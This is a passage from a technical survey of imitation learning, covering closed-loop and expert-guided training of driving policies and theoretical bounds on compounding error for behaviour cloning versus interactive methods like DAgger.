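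| *Rectify, Don't Regret* | The path nearest the recording at the start, then the same candidate without guidance | The rest of the recorded path |

Garcia-Cobo and colleagues tested RoaD in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real drives in three dimensions and renders the camera view when the car leaves the recorded path. Other road users follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car. The driving score is the average distance in kilometres between incidents.

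| Training | Driving score | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 0.444 | 5.3% |
| More cloning on real driving | 0.422 | 6.3% |
| Cloning on recorded paths, rendered in the simulator | 0.499 | 4.6% |
| RoaD | 0.630 | 2.4% |
| RoaD without choosing the path nearest the recording | 0.485 | 5.8% |
| RoaD without blending | 0.503 | 5.2% |

Training on the recorded paths rendered in the simulator gave about 30% of RoaD's gain, so part of the improvement came from the policy adapting to the simulator's images. The rest depended on steering the rollouts, because without steering the target is little more than what the policy would have done anyway. RoaD gained less when the simulator changed, raising the score from 0.33 to 0.58 on 75 scenes rebuilt with a different rendering method, compared with 0.28 to 0.75 with the original method.

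In traffic simulation, RoaD and CAT-K score almost the same on the Waymo test, at 0.7847 and 0.7846. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues compare these scores with 0.7591 for SMART-tiny, but that figure is from 2024, when the same CAT-K entry scored 0.7702. Their table thus seems to combine two versions of the metric, and it greatly overstates the gain over cloning. On a sample of validation scenes, RoaD raised its own starting model's score from 0.7653 to 0.7673. By then, several entries ranked above both methods. Some of these, such as SMART-R1, use reinforcement learning to optimise the realism score itself, so their higher scores are weaker evidence of how well closed-loop samples work.

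### Rollouts without guidance

Given how badly plain rollouts did in Zhang and colleagues' ablation, it is notable that those in *Rectify, Don't Regret* worked. Yadav and colleagues trained on recorded and drifted states together and tested the models over six seconds, with a new prediction every half second:

| Recordings | Collisions, cloned | Collisions, closed-loop | Off the road, cloned | Off the road, closed-loop |
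|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

When the models predicted all six seconds at once, the two kinds of training gave similar results, so the gain came from handling drift. On nuScenes, the collision rates were also the same for the first 1.5 seconds and diverged only after that.

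Several features of the method probably protect it from the left-turn problem. The program picks the recorded driver's manoeuvre at the start. Predictions are two seconds apart, so a six-second rollout has only two drifted starting points, whereas the token models in the ablation made a new choice 16 times. The probabilities of the candidates are trained only on recorded states, so the model cannot learn a false frequency of left turns from drifted ones.

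Training a car to aim for the recorded path from a drifted state made its driving smoother, although one might expect it to teach the car to jerk back. The share of sudden changes in acceleration above the comfort limit fell from 0.44% to 0.10%. Cloned models drifted further and then needed sharper corrections.

Yadav and colleagues also tried picking the nearest candidate again at each new prediction. At half-second intervals, this raised the average final error from 7.9 to 12.5 metres, because each candidate then trained on states that another one had produced. At two-second intervals, however, it lowered the collision rate from 2.38% to 1.92%.

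Yadav and colleagues also tested full unrolling, which TrafficSim and several later systems use. Each model had its fewest collisions at the prediction interval it had trained with and did worse at others. Models trained with each drifted state as a fixed input, as in DaD, also worked at shorter intervals. Yadav and colleagues suggest that full unrolling lets a model change its earlier predictions to reach states from which the rest is easy to predict, so it doesn't learn to recover.

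*Apollo World* (2026) also treats drifted states as fixed inputs, but it generates the rollout entirely from the model, using each road user's most likely movement. This kind of rollout scored lowest in the CAT-K ablation. *Apollo World* differs from that experiment in two ways that should help. It keeps the ordinary loss on recorded inputs alongside the rollout loss. Its rollout loss also compares positions and spreads each correction over the 32 most likely movements, whereas the loss in the ablation uses a single movement as the target.

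### Programs as experts

When only one car needs to learn, a simulator can supply an expert program that knows the position of every object. This program can choose an action from any state, including one on the wrong road, so the training targets no longer have to come from a recording. HG-DAgger relied on a person to notice danger and take over, and recent driving systems automate both tasks.

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, found that an expert's labels can be wrong where they matter most, shortly before a crash. Their student is SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, and about 80% of its failures on the Bench2Drive benchmark were collisions. Their expert, PDM-Lite, is a rule-based program that responds to a predicted collision mainly by braking along its planned route. Zhong and colleagues simulated the expert's plan from states just before the student's crashes.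 Some of these plans still ended in a crash, but DAgger would have added them to the dataset as correct labels.

RoG-DAgger checks every plan in a short simulation before using it as a label. When braking might not be enough, it also generates paths shifted sideways, away from the other road user's direction of motion. Inside junctions, it tries continuing at a quarter or half of the current speed as well as stopping. It discards plans that lead to a collision or leave the permitted lanes, then chooses the fastest of the rest, breaking ties by the smallest sideways shift. If no plan is left, the label is full braking.

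The same simulation determines when the expert takes over. Taking over too early keeps the student from reaching dangerous states, and taking over too late leaves no plan that can prevent the crash. The program hands control to the expert when braking alone can no longer prevent a crash but another plan still can. This is close to checking recoverability one state at a time. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) makes the general point that the states a policy reaches are not equally useful for training, because they differ in how recoverable they are. A separate data-collection run lets the student fail, because early takeovers would hide its failures. The expert also sees only what the student's camera can show, so its labels don't depend on a car the student cannot see.

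After this training, SimLingo's success rate on Bench2Drive rose by 6 percentage points. Its driving score rose from 22 to 45 on the longer routes of Longest6 v2, and its success rate rose from 55% to 63% on Fail2Drive, which contains unfamiliar situations. On Bench2Drive, it outperformed TakeAD, an earlier takeover method, and performed about as well as TakeVLA, another such method.

For some states, no source provides a good target. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, keeps only the states before the first infraction in a rollout. For some of these, it gives the policy no path to copy and only penalises plans that break a rule, such as by coming within 0.3 metres of a road edge or of another vehicle in the way.

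### A teacher that learned by trial and error

The expert can also learn to drive by reinforcement learning. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, trained one in a simulator that has no images, only a map and the positions of other road users, so trial and error takes little compute. The student, a model that drives from camera images, then drives by itself in AlpaSim. At each state the student reaches, the expert starts from the same position in the simple simulator and drives for a few seconds. The expert's path becomes the student's target. Each round adds 32 new rollouts, and training uses only the latest 512, so old states drop out of the dataset, unlike in the original DAgger.

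The scene score gives zero for a scene with an at-fault collision, a departure from the road or a deviation of more than 4 metres from the recorded path, and otherwise rewards progress. On 441 new scenes, two students scored as follows:

| Training | TransFuser (LTFv6) | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Cloning on recorded paths, rendered in the simulator | 12.8% | 25.2% |
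| RoaD's blending only | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| OPTED | 41.8% | 37.1% |

The cloned TransFuser model made the most accurate predictions of the four on recorded drives, with an average error of 0.60 metres compared with 4.34 for the released model, but it scored less than half as much when it drove. For VaVAM, however, cloning in the simulator accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain, so the ninefold improvement is mostly adaptation to the simulator's images and scenes.

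The comparison with RoaD is incomplete. Both students always produce the same path for the same input, so Da Col and colleagues could not choose among 64 samples and used only the blending. Under OPTED, TransFuser's at-fault collisions rose from 10.2% to 23.4% of scenes, while departures from the road nearly halved. Da Col and colleagues explain that the released model covers less distance before a scene ends, and that the distance between collisions is about the same for both versions.

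The teacher scored 64.8%, which limits how good the student can become. In a separate test where student and teacher had the same information, OPTED reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 simulated drives, while direct reinforcement learning on the same student needed 6.2 million. Training the teacher had taken 22 million drives, but those didn't require rendering images.

The choice of teacher affected the result, much as in the button game and the robot's hidden pauses. Two teachers with a memory of earlier states scored 97.4% and 97.7%, compared with 93.3% for the memoryless one. But their students drove only 66% and 56% as far between incidents as the teachers themselves, while the memoryless teacher's student drove 90% as far as its teacher. The students saw only the current state, and the program also placed each teacher in states it had not driven through, where the teachers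 with memory had no earlier states to use.

Some of the remaining failures had a cause other than drift. VaVAM isn't given the car's speed and was trained mostly on slow drives, so on motorways it planned paths that were too slow for the car's actual speed. The controller responded to the implied braking by swerving. Adding a limit on combined braking and steering forces to the controller, without retraining, raised the OPTED student's score from 37.1% to 50.6%, a larger gain than the 11.9 points by which OPTED had beaten cloning in the simulator.

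## When querying the expert helps, in theory, 2020 to 2026

The driving experiments owed part of their gains to things other than corrections, such as a better controller, so they leave open how much an expert's corrections can help in principle. The usual argument compares the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for cloning with DAgger's $uT\varepsilon$, but both bounds take the error rate $\varepsilon$ as given. They don't show how small $\varepsilon$ can get after $n$ recorded runs, or whether another method could do better with the same recordings. Since 2020, theorists have studied these questions through minimax results, which describe how well the best possible method does on the worst problem of a given kind.

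### Finite states

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, took a task with $S$ possible states and an expert who may act differently at different steps. The cloned policy copies the expert wherever the recordings show what the expert did, and guesses elsewhere. If the expert reaches a state at step $t$ with probability $p$, all $n$ recordings miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The state therefore adds at most $p(1-p)^n$ to the error rate at that step, which is never more than $1/(en)$. Adding up over $S$ states gives an error rate of at most $S/(en)$, and the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound turns this into

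$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\lesssim \frac{S\,T^2}{n},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants. With 100 states and 100 steps, getting within one step of the expert's cost takes on the order of a million runs.

Rajaraman and colleagues then proved that no method can improve on this in the worst case, even if it drives for $n$ runs itself and asks the expert in every state it reaches. Suppose each step takes the van to a random junction where one exit continues the route and the others lead to a car park with no way out. A junction that comes up at a given step with probability $1/n$ has about a 37% chance of not coming up at that step in any of the $n$ runs, whoever is driving. If it never came up, the learner has to guess the exit, and a wrong guess leaves the van stuck for the rest of the run.

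The quadratic growth does occur in this setting, even with DAgger. The result is also stronger than the 2010 example in which cloning attains $T^2\varepsilon$. That example assumes a learner with a given error rate, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that ordinary cloning solves it perfectly after one recorded run.

If the car park has no exit, recoverability $u$ is as large as $T$. If there is an exit nearby, $u$ is small, and a learner that drives in can ask the expert the way out. A cloned policy stays there because the recordings contain no car parks. In 2021, Rajaraman and others established this gap for finite-state policies that can differ at every step, where the extra loss grows as $uT$ with interaction and as $T^2$ without it.

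A learner that knows how the environment responds to each action, for example from a good simulator, can also do better without any queries. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues gave a method that copies the expert in recorded states and elsewhere chooses actions that keep its distribution of states close to the expert's. Its extra cost is at most of order $ST^{3/2}/n$, compared with a lower bound of $ST/n$.

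### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes unlimited data. The difficulty of the problem then depends on whether the policy class contains the expert and whether the expert ever visits the states that the learner reaches. The paper illustrates the possible cases with a drone that learns to fly through a forest.

In the easy regime, the policy class contains the expert. If the drone's policy can represent everything the pilot does, enough recordings drive the error $\varepsilon$ to zero, leaving none to compound.

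In the hard regime, the policy class does not contain the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. For example, a drone with too simple a policy drifts towards a tree, but no recording shows how to get away from one because the pilot always turned early. Spencer and colleagues conclude that error of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is then unavoidable without querying the expert.

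They call the case in between the Goldilocks regime. The policy is still too simple, but the pilot sometimes flies close to trees, so the recordings contain at least a few escapes. Suppose the learner visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. Its error rate on its own states is then at most $C\varepsilon$, and the recoverability theorem gives

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\min(uTC\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon).$$

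For $T=100$, $u=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the extra cost is at most 1.5 if $C=3$. If $C=20$, the bound is 10, the same as the quadratic bound.

Spencer and colleagues argue that a simulator can remove the factor $C$ without further queries. Their method, ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), runs the learner in the simulator to see which states it visits, then gives more weight to recorded examples from those states. If the drone spends ten times as long near trees as the pilot did, each recorded escape counts ten times. The extra cost is then at most $uT(\varepsilon+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in estimating the weights.

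Spencer and colleagues could not show the gain on standard benchmarks because plain cloning left almost no room for improvement. With 25 expert runs, cloning scored 5,349 to the expert's 5,496 on a simulated walking task, and 4,605 to 4,487 on a running task. The largest gap was on a four-legged robot, at 3,353 to 4,186, but both scores varied widely from run to run. They concluded that these benchmarks all belong to the easy regime, and that some earlier reports of weak cloning came from poor optimisation. A method that beats cloning on such a benchmark may therefore do so because the baseline was badly trained.

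### Why log loss changes the analysis

Problems in the easy regime can still need many recordings. A table with one entry for each state and step can represent any finite-state expert, yet the error bound for cloning from $n$ recordings was $ST^2/n$. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how much data cloning needs for any policy class that contains the expert, including neural networks. For the policies people use in practice, they found that a factor of $T$ in earlier bounds came from the analysis and not from cloning.

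Let $R$ be the largest possible total cost of a $T$-step run, and let $\Pi$ be a finite class of $|\Pi|$ policies. The older analysis first bounds the error rate per step after $n$ runs by a term of order $\ln|\Pi|/n$, then shows that an error rate of $\varepsilon$ adds at most $RT\varepsilon$ to the total cost. If each step can cost up to 1, then $R=T$, and the combined bound is of order $T^2\ln|\Pi|/n$.

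Either step can be tight, but for opposite kinds of error. Suppose a cloned van makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 runs of 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1%. If all the mistakes fall in one run, only that run is damaged. If they fall in 100 different runs, the van may fail in all 100. But a policy that errs in a tenth of all runs would almost certainly have disagreed with one of the recordings, so training would have ruled it out. The fraction of runs that contain any mistake limits the cost, and with $n$ recordings that fraction is at most about $\ln|\Pi|/n$.

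The logarithmic loss, or log loss, makes this precise. It is the sum of $-\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over all recorded actions, and it is also what language models minimise when they learn to predict the next token. Under a policy $\pi$, a whole run has probability

$$P_\pi(\text{run})=P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The environment's factors are the same for every policy. Minimising the log loss therefore picks the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, are most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood then give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

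$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_{\pi^*})\le\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},\qquad D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_{\text{runs}}\left(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q}\right)^2.$$

Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Each run counts as one example in the bound, however long it is, so $T$ does not appear.

### From distance to cost

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues proved that

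$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le 4R\,D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_{\pi^*}).$$

Let $\rho(\pi,\pi')$ be the probability that, while $\pi$ drives, $\pi'$ would choose differently at least once. The proof rests on three facts:

1. If the expert and the learner agree at every step, they produce the same run at the same cost. The difference in cost is therefore at most $R\,\rho(\pi^*,\hat\pi)$.
2. It makes no difference who drives. The probability that two policies agree throughout is the sum over all runs of $P(s_1)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which stays the same if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ change places. So $\rho(\pi^*,\hat\pi)=\rho(\hat\pi,\pi^*)$.
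3. A run in which the learner deviates from a deterministic expert has probability zero under the expert. Its whole probability therefore counts towards $D_H^2$, so $\rho(\hat\pi,\pi^*)$ is at most $D_H^2$.

(Arguing the third fact this way gives the theorem without the factor of 4.) The second fact removes the usual penalty for distribution shift, because the probability of at least one disagreement in a run is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the run, even though the error rate per step can be very different on their states.

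Together, the two results bound the extra cost of log-loss cloning by $8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For a million policies, 1,000 recorded runs and 95% confidence, the bound is 14% of $R$, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

0-1 loss gives the same rate if the class contains only deterministic policies and the learner matches every recorded action. But if optimisation stops $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ short of the best fit, the penalty can be $RT\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ with 0-1 loss, compared with only order $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ with log loss.

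### When the horizon drops out

The bound is independent of the horizon $T$ only if neither $R$ nor $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. If the cost is 1 for failing a task and 0 for completing it, then $R=1$ and, with $\ln|\Pi|$ fixed, longer tasks need no more recordings. If every step can cost 1, then $R=T$ and the number of recordings needed grows linearly with $T$, which previously only interactive methods had achieved.

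The size of the class depends on whether the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as ALVINN's network did and a transformer does. A class with a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, has $\ln|\Pi|$ proportional to $T$, so the quadratic growth returns. Rajaraman and colleagues studied such policies, so their lower bound is consistent with the new upper bound. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives the same two conditions, controlled costs and shared parameters, in its summary of the field.

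When the expert acts at random, the extra cost shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, and with $R=T$ the number of runs needed again grows as $T^2$. Foster and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in the worst case, with or without queries. The growth is linear in $T$ if no single action changes the expected total cost by more than a constant in either direction.

### Queries do not help in general

For any $n$ and $T$, Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every method loses at least a constant times $T/n$. The expert is deterministic and $u=1$, and the bound holds even if the learner knows the dynamics and can query the expert on all its runs. A driving example shows how this can happen. One drive in $n$ starts on an unfamiliar road and stays there throughout. The two policies differ only on that road, where each wrong action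 adds 1 to the loss. There is about a 37% chance that none of the $n$ drives starts there, so the learner has to guess. Half the time it guesses wrong and then acts wrongly at all $T$ steps in one drive out of $n$. Querying doesn't help because the learner cannot choose where a drive starts.

Log-loss cloning matches this rate up to a factor of $\ln|\Pi|$. So if the policy class contains the expert and shares parameters across steps, no interactive method can beat cloning on every problem, though one may do better on particular problems.

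Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with cloned networks of the same architecture as their experts, so the policy class contained the expert. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total did not grow with the horizon. As the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps, the gap to the expert did not grow on a simulated walking robot and shrank slightly on an Atari game. The gap did grow with length in a third task, where a small transformer had to close open brackets in the right order. The expert network also needed larger weights for longer sequences, which suggests that they required a more complex policy. The effect was similar but milder in a simple car game. The experiments support the claim about horizons, but they do not compare cloning with DAgger.

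### Where DAgger still wins

Foster and colleagues describe several situations in which interaction does help:

- **Separate policies for each step.** A version of DAgger with log loss has an extra cost of order $u\ln|\Pi|/n$, compared with $R\ln|\Pi|/n$ for cloning. The gain is large if the expert recovers quickly from mistakes.
- **An expert outside the class.** If the best policy in the class has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, cloning with 0-1 loss can lose $RT\varepsilon$ however many recordings there are.
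- **A complicated action that is easy to repair.** Suppose a driver picks a starting lane by an intricate random rule, but can reach the exit from any lane with one simple manoeuvre. A cloned policy has to learn the rule, because it has no reliable guide to the manoeuvre from lanes the driver avoids. With DAgger, the learner can pick a lane badly and learn the manoeuvre from there. In the two-step construction behind this example, DAgger needs a handful of runs, while cloning needs a number that grows with the complexity of the rule.
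- **Feedback about costs.** In a similar construction, AggreVaTe succeeds quickly where both DAgger and cloning need many runs.

In another example, the expert follows one of two policies, which can be told apart in a state that the expert never visits. A learner that deliberately goes to that state can identify the expert's policy almost at once. DAgger doesn't seek out such states, so it does no better than behaviour cloning.

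Foster and colleagues acknowledge that these constructions are artificial, and work on the question continued in 2026. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that on-policy distillation is optimal when the expert's feedback is noisy. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* examines representation trade-offs for methods that, like AggreVaTe, learn from values.

### Paying by the label

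The comparisons so far count runs, but a person who labels images after a run labels them one at a time. In the 2022 setting of Li and Zhang, the learner can query the expert on only some of the states in a run. As a rough calculation, suppose the learner asks about one random state in each run, so that $m$ labels give it $m$ separate examples from its own states. If its error rate on them falls to about $\ln|\Pi|/m$, as in ordinary supervised learning, the extra cost is about $uT\ln|\Pi|/m$. The same $m$ labels would cover only $m/T$ complete expert runs, so with $R=T$ the log-loss bound is of order $T^2\ln|\Pi|/m$.

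For $T=100$ and $u=5$, each label is about 20 times as useful when the learner chooses the state. On the unfamiliar road, for instance, a complete run supplies 100 copies of a label that is needed only once. The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of driving $m$ runs with an imperfect policy, and how easy ordinary demonstrations are to collect, since a driver produces labels just by driving.

### Continuous actions

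Steering angles and joint torques are continuous, so a learner will almost never match the expert's action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which $n$ exact samples of a smooth curve are enough to learn it to within about $1/n$, yet the 0-1 loss can still be 1. For a deterministic expert, the Hellinger distance has the same problem, so neither the quadratic bound nor the log-loss bound applies. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound.

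Errors can do so even in systems that look safe. Simchowitz and colleagues call a system exponentially stable if the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a constant factor at each step. They require this of the system when left alone, and also when the expert controls it. They then construct a family of such problems in which a learner can reach a training error of order $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, but any smooth deterministic policy has an execution cost of at least a constant times

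$$\min\left(1.05^{T}\varepsilon,\;c\right)$$

on some member of the family, where $c$ depends on how smooth the policy is. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130. The result holds for any method that learns only from expert data and returns a policy of this kind, including offline reinforcement learning. Adding the same random noise to the policy in every state does not help.

The proof relies on two systems, each with coordinates $x$ and $y$, that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings, because $x$ is always zero in the relevant ones. Suppose the learner's action is $a$ times the displacement in $x$. In one setting of the construction, each step then multiplies the displacement by $1.2+a$ in the first system and by $a-0.95$ in the second. The first expert uses $a=-1.2$ and the second uses $a=0.95$, so each returns $x$ to zero in one step. But the two factors always differ by 2.15,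 so at least one has an absolute value of 1.075 or more. The best compromise, $a=-0.125$, gives factors of 1.075 and −1.075, which magnify a small error about 1,400 times over 100 steps.

Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but the first is stable when left alone only because $y$ feeds back into $x$. The expert's recorded actions cancel that feedback, so a learner that copies them cancels it too. The initial small displacement in $x$ comes from another part of the state space, where the expert follows a curve that the learner can only approximate.

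If the system is unstable when left alone, the factor can be $2^T$. No method that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can avoid this, whatever policy it returns, because the learner does not know the dynamics and so cannot choose a safe policy. The errors of forecasting models can also grow exponentially.

Queries solve this problem because a single label from a state with $x\ne0$ reveals whether the expert uses −1.2 or 0.95. Li and Zhang noted in 2023 that recoverability extends to continuous actions if the expert's cost-to-go changes by at most $u$ times the change in the action. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if a policy stabilises the system, its own cost-to-go meets this condition. When the expert stabilises the system, DAgger's argument therefore bounds the learner's extra cost by $uT$ times its average distance from the expert's action on the states the learner visits.

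These are worst-case results. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the horizon.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard example, the execution cost of ordinary cloning rose during training while its validation loss fell. Random actions did better than the learned policies in the long run because the system damped the effects of those actions. Policies that carried out several actions before observing the state again avoided exponential growth in error.

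Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why such action chunks help. A policy that reacts to its own displacement at every step can magnify it, as in the two systems above. During a chunk the policy doesn't react, so a stable system has time to damp the displacement. Suppose the system shrinks a displacement by 10% a step, and the policy's reaction at the start of a chunk can magnify it fivefold. A chunk of 16 steps is enough to leave the displacement smaller than it was before the reaction, since $5\times0.9^{16}\approx0.93$.

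Zhang and colleagues proved that when action chunks exceed a modest length, which grows only logarithmically with the system's constants, the squared error over a whole run is at most the squared training error times a constant that doesn't depend on $T$. This guarantee requires the policy to carry out the whole chunk, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts 16 actions and uses only the first.

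Slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate on a simulated tool-hanging task, even though the policies saw the full state. This explanation is compatible with Zeng and colleagues', which attributed most of the benefit to pauses in human data.

Action chunks don't help if the system is unstable without feedback, because errors grow while the policy acts without new observations. For robot arms, a low-level controller that tracks a target position usually provides the stability. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add noise to the expert's commands during data collection, as in DART, but their noise has the same fixed size in all directions and does not depend on the learner's errors.

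This works because the system under expert control magnifies noise most in the directions where a learner's errors would grow, so the recorded states spread most widely in those directions. The method needs a smooth expert who can stabilise the system, and smooth dynamics. Some runs must also be free of noise. Otherwise, the noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal path, and the learner keeps an error that more data cannot remove.

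In simulation, plain noise injection did about as well as iterative methods on a running robot. On a humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than plain noise, because early policies produced poor rollouts or DART shaped the noise too aggressively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated interaction with the expert isn't necessary. But the expert still has to give new demonstrations under disturbance, which an existing log of ordinary driving doesn't contain.

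### When the model class is wrong

Language models choose from a finite set of tokens, so the log-loss analysis does apply to them, but a small model cannot match the distribution of all human text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how far a trained model can fall short of the best model in its class. With unlimited data, they ask for the smallest factor $K$ such that

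$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi},P_{\pi^*})\le K\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2(P_\pi,P_{\pi^*}).$$

For next-token prediction with log loss, $K$ grows at least in proportion to the length $T$. Suppose one text in 10,000 is of a rare kind that the class cannot model together with the others. Model A reproduces ordinary texts perfectly, but gives every token of a rare text 100 times too little probability. For texts of 1,000 tokens, A's average excess loss is $0.0001\times1{,}000\times\ln100\approx0.46$ per text. Model B handles the rare kind but is slightly wrong throughout ordinary texts, with an excess loss of 0.4 per text. Training therefore selects B, although B's squared Hellinger distance from the truth is over a thousand times larger than A's. If A gave some tokens of the rare texts a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, and $K$ can be infinite too.

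Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no method that fits one step at a time can do better than a factor proportional to $T$ in the worst case. This includes forward training, so generating the earlier steps from the learner's own policy doesn't avoid the limit. However, the proof uses a case where the best model's error is only $2^{-T}$, so it provides little evidence about models that are badly wrong.

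The data contain enough information to do better. A method that compares candidate models on whole sequences achieves a constant $K$, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring $K$ close to a constant for a simple class of models that are linear in fixed features. When there are only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor $T$ by any chosen constant, but larger constants require more computation.

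### Assumptions and guarantees

The table leaves out constants and most logarithms. Here $n$ is the number of runs, and $\varepsilon$ is the average error per step, measured on the expert's states for cloning and on the learner's own states for interaction. Except in the last row, the entries are extra cost relative to the expert, where each step costs at most 1.

| Assumptions | Cloning | With interaction |
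|---|---|---|
| Finite states, separate policy for each step, no recovery | $ST^2/n$ | $ST^2/n$ |
| The same, but the expert recovers at cost $u$ | $ST^2/n$ | $uST/n$ |
| Class contains a deterministic expert, shared parameters | $T\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | No better in general: at least $T/n$ on some tasks |
| The same, with an expert who acts at random | $T\sqrt{\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ | No better in general |
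| Expert outside the class, but visits the learner's states at least $1/C$ times as often | $\min(uTC\varepsilon,\,T^2\varepsilon)$ | $uT\varepsilon$ |
| Expert outside the class, never visits some of the learner's states | $T^2\varepsilon$ | $uT\varepsilon$ |
| Continuous actions, stable system, smooth deterministic policy | At least $1.05^T\varepsilon$ on some tasks, up to a cap; no growth with $T$ if the policy uses long enough chunks | $uT\varepsilon$ |
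| Continuous actions, system unstable without the expert | At least $2^T\varepsilon$ on some tasks, up to a cap; noisy demonstrations can prevent this | $uT\varepsilon$ |
| Next-token prediction, true distribution outside the class | Squared Hellinger distance up to about $T$ times the best in the class, or worse if probabilities can be near zero | At least about $T$ times the best on some tasks for forward training |
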